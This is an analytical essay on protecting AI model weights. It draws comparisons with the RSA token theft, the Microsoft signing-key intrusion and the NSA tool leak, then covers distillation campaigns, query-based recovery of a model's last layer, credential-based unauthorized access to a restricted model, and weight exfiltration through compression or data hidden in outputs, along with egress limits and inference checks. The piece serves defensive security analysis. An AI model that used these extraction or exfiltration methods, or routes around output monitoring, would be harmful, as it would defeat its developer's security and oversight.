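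In March 2011 intruders broke into RSA's network and took information about its security tokens. The company said little at the time about what they had taken. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) described the loss as the secret keys that generated the tokens' codes, for a product with tens of millions of users. The intruders got the keys from RSA's network without having to break into any tokens.

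RSA detected its intruders while the attack was under way, which was unusual. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee, Coviello (2011), then RSA's executive chairman, cited a Verizon study in which 86 percent of victims had learned of a breach from someone else. He credited early detection with letting the company warn its customers quickly. Early detection did not prevent the theft, however. A secret that fits in a small file can be stolen before anyone understands the alarm.

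Official accounts disagree about the damage. Coviello testified in October 2011 that RSA knew of only one attack that might have used the stolen information, and that it had failed. This was apparently the attempt on the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, which SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011) also reported as thwarted. Five months later, General Keith B. Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, told senators that intruders had breached the systems of some users outside the Defense Department soon after the theft (*Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, 2012). Both men had interests at stake, since Coviello had customers to reassure and Alexander was defending his command's budget. Alexander probably had better information, but he gave no names or numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many companies the thieves got into.

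Alexander also told the committee that China was behind the theft, according to Breaking Defense (2012). He said that if China could steal from RSA, almost all companies were vulnerable.

RSA responded by replacing tokens. A new seed is easy to generate, but the seeds were stored inside devices that people carried, so customers had to hand out new devices. The Defense Department replaced every token it had. RSA extended its replacement offer in June, after the Lockheed attack and nearly three months after it had announced the theft. Its parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on replacing tokens and monitoring transactions, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Once a customer switched to new tokens, whatever the thieves had on the old ones was useless.

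### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government began reading email in accounts belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers got in with a stolen key. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a digital pass and signs it, and the mail server checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who has the signing key can forge passes. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail servers checked passes made it work for business and government accounts too. The key and the flaw together let the hackers open practically any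 mailbox on the service.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, concluded that the intrusion should never have happened. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But the company replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after the procedure contributed to a large outage that year. No alarm warned anyone that an old key was still valid. Two years after the key should have been retired, the intruders used it to open the mailboxes of officials preparing for the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

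The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. The department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to flag unusual access to mailboxes. When the rule raised an alert, analysts investigated it despite earlier false alarms and called Microsoft on June 16. Few other victims, if any, had bought those logs.

After Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, the hackers almost immediately went back to sending deceptive emails to regain access. Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key, so anyone who still tried to sign a pass with it had to be an intruder, and Microsoft could use those attempts to work out what the hackers had reached. A thief can benefit from a stolen signing key only by presenting something signed with it to the owner's systems, which gives the owner a chance to notice.

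#### Nobody knows how they got it

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a disloyal insider and a quantum computer able to break the underlying mathematics. In September 2023 it announced a probable explanation. A signing system had crashed in 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, including the key, for debugging. Under this explanation, engineers then moved the copy to a less protected network, where the hackers had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realized that it had never found a memory copy containing the key, but it took six months to correct the public statement. When the review ended, Microsoft still thought some operational error of this kind was the most likely explanation, but could not prove it.

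If that explanation is right, the secret escaped through ordinary maintenance. Model weights could leak the same way, because machines that run models also crash, and engineers need to look at what was in their memory. A full copy of a large model's memory would take up terabytes, so it might attract attention where a few hundred extra bytes would not. But engineers who routinely move very large files may not find another one strange.

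Even so, the Microsoft theft is weak evidence that determined spies can always steal keys. The Board asked the other large American cloud companies how they protected their keys, and found that every protection it later recommended was already in use at one or more of them. These included replacing keys automatically, keeping them in isolated hardware, and recording every pass when it was issued, so that a forged one would match no record. Any of these would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Microsoft lost the key because it had neglected protections that worked at other companies. AI companies have no equally mature set of protections for keeping weights from the same hackers.

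Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind both the RSA theft and the intrusions that Google disclosed in 2010. If they are right, some of the same people have spent well over a decade studying how large companies check identities and trying to steal the secrets those checks depend on from one company after another. AI developers should expect attackers to pursue model weights with similar patience.

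### When the NSA lost its hacking tools

Spy agencies break into computers with software that exploits flaws the manufacturer hasn't fixed. They have to keep each flaw secret, because the manufacturer will fix any flaw it learns about. By 2016 anyone who followed the subject knew that the US National Security Agency had a large collection of these tools, but not which flaws they exploited.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction a set of NSA tools. Nobody met its price, according to mnemonic's *Threat Advisory* (2017), and over the following months the group published tools for free. The largest release came on April 14, 2017. The group's identity has never become public. In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, Schneier (2017) reasoned that someone had stolen the files in 2013 and kept quiet for three years, which suggested a government,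 and his best guess was Russia. He also reported a common guess that the thieves had found the tools on an outside server that the NSA used to launch its operations. Both are informed guesses, and the second fits how hacking tools are used, since an agency has to send them across the internet and run them on other people's machines.

Other people began using the tools very quickly. By September 19, 2016, about a month after the first release, hackers had used leaked tools against some customers of the network company Cisco, according to a news report cited in CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-affiliated research center. The April 2017 release did far more damage. On May 12, four weeks later, the program WannaCry used one of the NSA's tools to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding a ransom.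 NotPetya followed on June 27. Each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

The NSA had tried to limit the harm by telling Microsoft about the leaked tools, as IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reported. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool that WannaCry used. The patch worked on every computer that had it, but a great many didn't. One company can cancel a signing key with a single decision, whereas making a stolen hacking tool harmless requires millions of computer owners to install a patch, and some never will.

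Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of the NSA's hacking tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, according to Fortune (2017). A stolen missile is less of a problem in that the thief can fire it only once and the military will notice it is missing. The NSA's tools were copied, so the agency still had all of them after the theft, as did everyone who downloaded them.

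#### The group that didn't wait for the leak

At least one foreign group had an NSA tool before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec (*Buckeye*) found that the Buckeye hacking group, which other researchers connect to China, was using a version of the tool by March 2016. This version differed from the published one, so the group may have got it some other way. CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer security team, noted that nobody knew how Buckeye got the tool. One plausible explanation is that Buckeye rebuilt it from traces found on a computer the NSA had attacked.

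A secret in use can be taken from its owner's files or captured by the people it is used against. The Shadow Brokers' unidentified source got hold of the NSA's files, while Buckeye may only have needed to be attacked with the NSA's tools. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has an advantage over the NSA, because its customers receive only the model's answers. It gives up some of this advantage when it installs a model on another organization's premises.

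The case also weakens the common assumption that a government agency could guard weights better than a company. The NSA had more secrecy, more money and stricter vetting than any AI developer, yet it lost files it had strong reasons to protect. It was also using those files for risky work, which may matter more than who was guarding them.

### Source code

Thousands of employees at a large technology company may need to read and change its source code, the text that programmers write and computers turn into software, so the company can't lock it in a sealed device. Of the secrets compared here, source code has the most insiders and probably the weakest protection.

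In January 2010 Google announced that attackers based in China had broken into its network, stolen intellectual property and targeted particular people's email accounts. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen other companies, but only Google publicly confirmed the attack and blamed China. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the attackers wanted to know where Google and the other companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it, how the companies deployed it, and where they managed the keys for it.

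So the thieves wanted the code partly to learn how the system worked. Kerckhoffs would have advised Google to assume they would get it, and a well-designed login system should stay secure even then. But real systems have mistakes, and someone who can read the code has a better chance of finding them. Thirteen years later, a flaw in how Microsoft's mail servers checked passes let hackers use a stolen consumer key to open government mailboxes. Microsoft doesn't know how the hackers found that flaw, but suggested they may have used trial and error.

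After the intrusion, Google began recording passes when it issued them, automated the replacement of keys where it could, and rebuilt its network so that it no longer trusted a computer just for being inside it. The Board criticized Microsoft for learning less from the same period. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email, and in March it added that the intruders had also gained access to some of its source code repositories.

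These thefts did not produce a rival Google or Windows. A company that stole Google's code in 2009 would still have needed Google's data centers, web index and customers, as well as the engineers who understood how the pieces fit together. The stolen code would also have gone out of date as Google changed its own. Source code resembles the stealth fighter's blueprints more than it resembles a file of weights, because a thief needs much else to make use of it.

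Weights should be somewhat easier to guard than source code, because most staff can work with a model without being able to read or copy the file. But source code is still a fair guide to what happens when a company gives its most valuable files only ordinary corporate protection. State hackers have stolen such files from some of the world's most technically capable companies.

### How weights compare with keys

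Because model weights are so large, their theft is easier to detect than the theft of a cryptographic key. The public modulus of a common RSA key takes up 256 bytes, and the file of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about six billion times as large. An employee could copy a key onto a slip of paper. K3 would fit on a pocket-sized drive, but the employee would have to connect the drive to a machine that holds the weights and copy more than a terabyte onto it, and a careful company can watch for both steps.

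But size also makes it harder to put weights in a sealed device, which is the best protection keys have. A security module needs only a small processor to sign a message, while running a model takes the full power of the most advanced chips available. Even for keys, the Board accepted that ordinary security modules may not meet the demands of the largest cloud services, though it still recommended isolated storage. Engineers are trying to build comparable protection around AI chips, but the hardware they have to seal is much larger and faster than a security module.

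Weights are also in many more places than an important signing key, which a company can keep in a handful of modules. Keeping 10,000 agents busy takes about 3,300 chips, by the earlier estimate for a model like K3. That is more than 400 eight-chip machines, each holding a large part of the weights or a complete copy, and any complete copy is enough for a thief. A company can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each customer a different key, but it can't do the same with models because it would have to train every one.

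#### What the owner can do after a theft

The largest difference between signing keys and model weights is what the owner can do after a theft. A signing key is valuable only because the owner's systems accept it, and the owner can make them reject it. Microsoft did this eight days after the State Department's call. RSA also managed it, though it took months and tens of millions of dollars. Replacing a stolen secret limits the loss, but whoever took the State Department's 60,000 emails still has them.

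A thief can run a stolen model on his own chips, without relying on the owner's systems. Even if the owner trains a new model at great expense, the stolen one will work as well as before. The thief also doesn't have to reveal himself by using it, as Storm-0558 did each time it presented a forged login token. Microsoft found those intruders because a customer noticed their activity in its mailboxes. The owner of stolen weights may never get such a clue, so its best chance of catching the thief is during the copying.

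#### Does using the secret reveal it?

Sella Nevo argued in AI Frontiers that long experience has shown a key can stay secret through heavy use, but that nobody can yet give the same assurance for a model connected to the internet.

The assurance for keys is partly mathematical. Cryptographers imagine an attacker who can choose as many messages as he likes and have the owner sign them. They call the signature scheme secure if any such attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message the owner never signed. Someone who recovered the key could sign anything, so a secure scheme can't be leaking its key through its signatures. For some schemes, cryptographers have also proved that a successful attack would provide a way to solve a famous hard problem, such as factoring very large numbers.

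Designers of cryptographic systems learned some of their defenses from mistakes. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to use a key can reveal the key, even if the mathematics is perfect. Designers learned to make the timing independent of the key. Researchers later found similar leaks in power consumption and radio emissions, which designers also had to address. A model developer faces the same physical leaks on more complicated machines and has had far fewer years of practice at preventing them.

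No one has a definition of this sort for models, and it is hard to see how a complete one could exist. A signature can be useful without revealing anything about the key, but a model's answer is useful because it shows what the model can do. A rival that collects enough answers can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. A developer might be able to prove that the answers don't reveal the exact weights, but not that they reveal nothing useful to a rival.

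Nevo's comparison is sound, with two qualifications. First, the assurance for keys depends on hard problems staying hard, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that decades without a successful attack are not a guarantee. Second, so far as anyone knows, neither RSA's secrets nor Microsoft's key got out through use. The RSA thieves took stored secrets from the company's network, and Microsoft's best guess is that its key leaked during maintenance. Even if someone solved Nevo's problem, and a model could answer questions forever without exposing its weights, its developer would still have all the problems that Microsoft had with its key.

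### The closest match

| | Can a thief use a copy at once? | Can the owner make a stolen copy useless? | Who needs direct access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | Yes, against the owner's systems | Yes, by cancelling it | Almost nobody, if it stays in a sealed device |
| Hacking tool | Yes | Partly, if the manufacturer issues a repair and people install it | The agency's hackers, and it runs on the target's machines |
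| Source code | Rarely as a finished product | No, but it goes out of date | Many programmers |
| Model weights | Yes, with enough chips | No | A few engineers, and the machines that run the model |

Model weights most resemble the NSA's hacking tools. Both are finished products that took skilled people a long time to make, and both work for anyone who has a copy, without the owner's help or knowledge. A thief can secretly hold a copy of either for years or publish it in an afternoon. Keys are a more encouraging comparison, and engineers should learn from them, but owners of stolen keys have most often protected themselves by cancelling the keys, and stolen weights can't be cancelled.

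An AI developer has a better chance than the NSA had of keeping its secret, but can do much less if the secret is stolen. The NSA had to send its hacking tools out onto hostile computers, and they were small enough for anyone to download, but a developer can keep several terabytes of weights on machines it controls. After a theft, the NSA could ask Microsoft to patch the flaw the stolen tool exploited, and every computer that installed the patch was safe from that tool, whereas no manufacturer can issue a patch against a stolen model.

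## How much of a model can be had without taking its weights?

During the war, the Allies showed Ultra decrypts to a small number of cleared readers. A company that sells access to an AI model shows its output to anyone who pays, including competitors and foreign governments. Even if the weights never leave the company's machines, a rival can use the model and distill it by training another model on its output.

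### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of a stronger model called the teacher. A company that wanted to distill a competitor's skill at programming would do roughly this:

1. Start with a model of its own that has already learned language and general facts from a huge amount of text.
2. Collect a large number of programming tasks.
3. Send the tasks to the teacher and save the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
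4. Throw out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
5. Train the student on what is left.

In the last step, the student sees a task *x* and the teacher's answer, which is a series of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, given everything that came before it. The better the student predicts the teacher's words, the smaller *L* becomes. The student's weights don't have to resemble the teacher's, and the two models can differ in size and design.

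Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who popularized distillation in 2015, trained the student model on the teacher model's probabilities for every possible answer. Those probabilities contain more information than a single answer, because they show which wrong answers the teacher rated as nearly right. A paying customer normally gets only the text, so an outsider has less information to train on than the owner does.

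Leading companies also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledged. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

### What the student learns well and badly

A model's style is the easiest part of it to copy. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the small models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style without most of its knowledge, and had improved very little at tasks that the collected answers didn't cover.

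Reasoning transfers much better when the student can see it written out. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model. One student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error, without a teacher, it solved 47 percent. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could read all of its reasoning. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of its Claude models' reasoning, partly to make this kind of copying harder.

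These results suggest that a distiller can get a specific, checkable skill fairly cheaply. Distillation works less well for rare facts and for abilities the distiller never thought to ask about, and it requires a good model to start from. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign companies could not reproduce the full abilities of American models this way, but could make similar ones and sell them for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

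### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on a large scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had taken billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

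The agencies wrote that the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies were claiming that Beijing probably knew, which is much weaker than claiming that it gave the orders.

American developers don't offer their models in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", cloud providers, and services that combine many models and hide the user's identity. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. If a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

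The agencies specifically alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios had made the same accusation in July. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3's downloadable weights contain some of Fable 5's capabilities, although as far as the public knows, nobody has stolen Fable 5's own weights. It would also help explain how open-weight models stay within months of the best private ones.

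The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. However, their list of the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 can't be right as written, because it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

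#### How Beijing and the companies replied

The Chinese government rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson instead defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

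Neither ministry addressed the specific claims. Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that no company was publicly known to have rebutted them either. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

Another part of the Chinese government seems to have taken some of the claims seriously. On September 10, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent Claude their own users' conversations, some of which contained sensitive information. China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation doesn't prove the allegation, but the regulator probably wouldn't have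 opened it if it considered the allegation absurd.

#### The developers' own counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI also told a congressional committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

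In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September the company was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. These operators targeted Claude's reasoning in particular. The two periods overlap, and Anthropic may have recognized more of the traffic later, so the figures don't show that the campaign grew fivefold.

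All of these counts come from companies that compete with the accused and want protection from them. Outsiders can't check how many of the exchanges ended up in anyone's training data.

An set of 151 million exchanges is large for this kind of training but small compared with all the data a leading model is trained on. If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be about 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many. So a distiller still has to do most of the basic training itself, even if much of the resulting model's skill comes from the teacher's answers.

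### Reading weights through the interface

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also recovered some of a commercial model's weights just by sending it queries, as they report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Their attack relied on a simple property of a model's last layer.

Just before it produces a token, a language model has an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*. It multiplies *h* by a table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

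scores = *Wh*

The vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens or more, but *d*, the width of the model, is much smaller, often a few thousand. An attacker can collect any number of lists of scores, but at most *d* of them can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. The attacker can therefore find *d* by counting the independent lists, and can use the same lists to recover *W* itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

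OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower any token's score. The researchers could work out the complete list of scores by raising the scores of one group of tokens after another.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack also revealed the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then in wide use, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000.

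The last layer is a very small part of a large model. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it is a table of 50,257 by 12,288, or about 618 million weights, roughly 0.35 percent of the total. The method doesn't work on the layers underneath, where the arithmetic is no longer a single multiplication.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI stopped letting customers' adjustments change the probabilities it reported, and Google modified its interface too. Developers could fix this leak by removing a feature few customers needed, but they can't stop distillation that way because it uses the answers customers pay for.

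### Using Claude Mythos Preview without having it

In April 2026 a few people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they got in on the day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. They then used the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking, and gave screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence.

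Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. So there is no evidence that anyone in the group came close to getting the weights. But they didn't need the weights to use one of the world's most capable models, within the limits Anthropic had set, for as long as the credentials worked.

The case suggests that restricting access does not protect a model well. The users were hobbyists, as far as anyone knows, and they were still using the model when a journalist heard about it. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit a contractor's employee, and it would not reveal its access by demonstrating the model to the press.

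But the group had much less than a copy of the model. Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the credentials, and every question they asked went through machines that somebody else could monitor. That would matter a lot to a spy, because anyone who plans a break-in with Claude's help is showing the plan to an American company that looks for such plans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyber, surveillance and influence operations that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

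| What the rival has | Can the owner take it away? | Can the owner watch its use? | How good is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Yes, one account at a time | Yes | As good as the original, with the owner's restrictions |
| A distilled copy | No | No | Usually weaker, especially outside the skills it was trained on |
| The weights | No | No | As good as the original, and the thief can train the restrictions away |

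### Are the weights still worth guarding?

If a rival can get most of what it wants by paying for access to a model, guarding the weights protects less than it seems to, and stealing them becomes less attractive. The $10 million operation in the earlier example, with a 5 percent chance of obtaining a secret worth $1 billion, is a good bet for a rival with no alternative. But a rival that can distill the model should count only the value the weights would add. Once distillation supplies more than 80 percent of the value, the operation is no longer worth its cost.

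Nobody has measured how much of a model's value can be had without taking its weights, and the share must vary widely with the use. A distilled model may be nearly as good as the original at answering customers' questions. But a slightly weaker model may find no flaws in well-defended software, so the original could be worth almost as much to a state that already has a good copy as to a state without one.

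Distillation alone is a bad way to take the lead, because the distiller has to wait for someone else to build a better model and then needs chips to train its own. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent overstated the limits of distillation when he said that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." A student model can learn from several teachers, as the six companies' models allegedly did, and its developer can then improve it by other methods.

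Supporters of guarding weights also point out that a developer can cut off a distiller's access. A developer can close any one account, but Anthropic's figures give little reason to think it can stop a whole campaign. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot and DeepSeek in February and was still reporting on both in September. Closing an account also doesn't recover the answers a rival has already saved.

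The agencies recommended that developers who suspect distillation slightly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training. But an altered answer, like a decoy file, is often easy to check, and the agencies wrote that Chinese companies have systems for detecting such countermeasures. A developer that suspects the wrong account will also give worse answers to an honest customer.

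Limiting who can use a model works better, though the developer loses sales. Outsiders can't distill a model they have never been able to query. To copy an unreleased model, or abilities that a developer reserves for trusted testers, a rival has to steal the weights or obtain someone else's access. Even a rival that only wants to distill would gain more from the weights than from access, because it could then query the model without limit, read all of its reasoning and probabilities, and train a smaller model that needs fewer chips to run.

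## Can physical barriers be rebuilt around a file?

A rival that can't query a model has to steal its weights, so the owner needs to make copying them slow, easy to detect or impossible. Earlier weapons programs got much of this protection from the size and location of their facilities. A uranium plant was too big to steal, and Los Alamos stood on a remote mesa behind guarded fences. Engineers have to build comparable barriers around a file.

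### How long does it take to copy the file?

The size of a weight file helps its owner. The time it takes to send a file over a network is

*t* = *S* / (*c* × *b*)

where *S* is the size of the file in bits, *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and *b* is the outbound rate in bits per second. A 2-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, so a thief who can send a gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second he needs a hundred times as long.

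| Outbound rate | Whole file | File compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |

Older secrets were much smaller than model weights. The 10,000 pages that spies took from the atomic bomb project would be about 30 megabytes as plain text. Sending them out at the slower rate would take under half a minute, and sending a 256-byte cryptographic key would take a fifth of a millisecond.

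But size protects a file only if somebody limits or watches the traffic. Chinese hackers took fifty terabytes from Pentagon servers, 25 times the size of the file in this example. The formula also covers only theft over a network. Someone inside the building could carry out a copy on a pocket-sized drive, so the owner needs locked rooms and searches as well as slow connections.

A slow transfer helps mainly because it gives the owner time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues modeled this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) by assuming the owner has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day. If the copying takes *t* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵗ. With a 5 percent chance of detection per day, a thief who needs 18.5 days succeeds about 39 percent of the time, while one who needs 1.9 days succeeds about 91 percent.

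This model probably overstates the owner's chance of catching a thief over long periods. If the alarms don't cover the place where the thief is working, they will miss him on the thirtieth day as they did on the first. The hackers who forged Microsoft logins read other people's email for weeks before the State Department noticed. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models, apparently in the same episode that let hobbyists use Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, though Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

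Nobody took any weights in that case, and a company should watch the machines that hold weights much more closely than it watches a contractor's account. But an 18-day delay helps only if the company notices the thief within that time.

### Limits on outgoing data

An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It sets *b* in the formula. If separate hardware enforces the limit, it holds even against an intruder who has taken over all the computers behind that hardware.

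Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it tightened security for the release of Claude Opus 4. It called the limits preliminary and didn't publish the figures. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to very probably catch a thief before he finished copying the weights, even if he had already broken into much of its network.

A company that serves the public can't set the limit very low, because it has to send them answers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 that developers allow their servers only as much outbound traffic as customers need. The protection this gives depends on the number of customers. A limit of 10 megabits per second allows 108 gigabytes out a day. Brown and colleagues assumed in one scenario that an average customer generates ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, the limit would be enough for 3.6 million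 customers.

A billion such customers would need 30 terabytes a day. A cap high enough for them would also let out a 2-terabyte file in about an hour and a half. Pictures or speech would require an even higher cap, since a one-megabyte picture takes up as much space as a month of one customer's text.

The owner of a very busy service still has some protection. A thief can't use all the outgoing bandwidth without cutting off the customers, and a terabyte going to one address would stand out. But the thief might hide pieces of the file in answers that look normal, and an egress limit would let those through along with the legitimate answers.

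### How far can a thief shrink the file?

Tenfold compression is plausible. Engineers normally compress models at most about fourfold, because they want the smaller version to work right away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with more training, and Brown and colleagues found that this allows much stronger compression. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights sixteenfold and retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much text as its developer had used. Its accuracy on a standard test of knowledge fell by only 1.6 percent.

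They also suggested that Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, might shrink 160-fold. They inferred this from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of what the model could still do. The result for a model with 7 billion weights was less alarming. After roughly tenfold compression and a much shorter retraining, it scored 48.5 percent on the knowledge test, compared with about 70 percent for the original and 25 percent for random guessing.

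These figures are relative to files that store each weight in 16 bits, so sixteenfold compression leaves about one bit per weight. Kimi K3 already stores most of its weights in 4 bits, so reducing them to one bit would shrink its file only about fourfold. Nobody has publicly shown that a leading model's file can be made ten times smaller than the version its owner stores. A careful defender should still plan for tenfold compression, because the method may work better on larger models and other people will improve it.

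Brown and colleagues also studied defenses and thought the most attractive was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that lets the owner prove where a stolen copy came from. The watermark is cheap, but it works only after the theft and only if the owner can examine the copy, which a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to allow.

### Checking what the model sends out

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch a thief who hides data in a model's answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who runs the same weights on the same question with the same seed should get nearly the same answer. The owner can therefore have a separate, well-protected machine redo the calculation and flag any answer the model was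 unlikely to have produced.

The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so a thief could still hide a little data in the output. On an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the researchers cut the share of output a thief could use to less than 0.5 percent, which would make the theft take more than 200 times as long. In their example, a service that sends out a terabyte a day could lose a one-terabyte model in about a day without the check, and in more than 200 days with it. Checking takes less computing time than answering, because a model can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one.

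It's less clear how well the method would work in a large business. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the lower rate applies to each answer, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day to sort through. The checking machine also needs its own copy of the weights, which is one more copy to guard. And the method covers only the answers, so it does nothing about stolen backups or disloyal employees.

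#### What a year of protection would cost

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many customers a company could serve behind an egress limit. Suppose a thief controls the company's servers and can compress a 2-terabyte file tenfold. To keep the thief from getting the whole file out within a year, the company would have to hold all outgoing data that year below 200 gigabytes. That is about 51 kilobits per second, a little less than the top speed of a telephone modem in the late 1990s, and would be enough to serve about 18,000 of the text customers described above.

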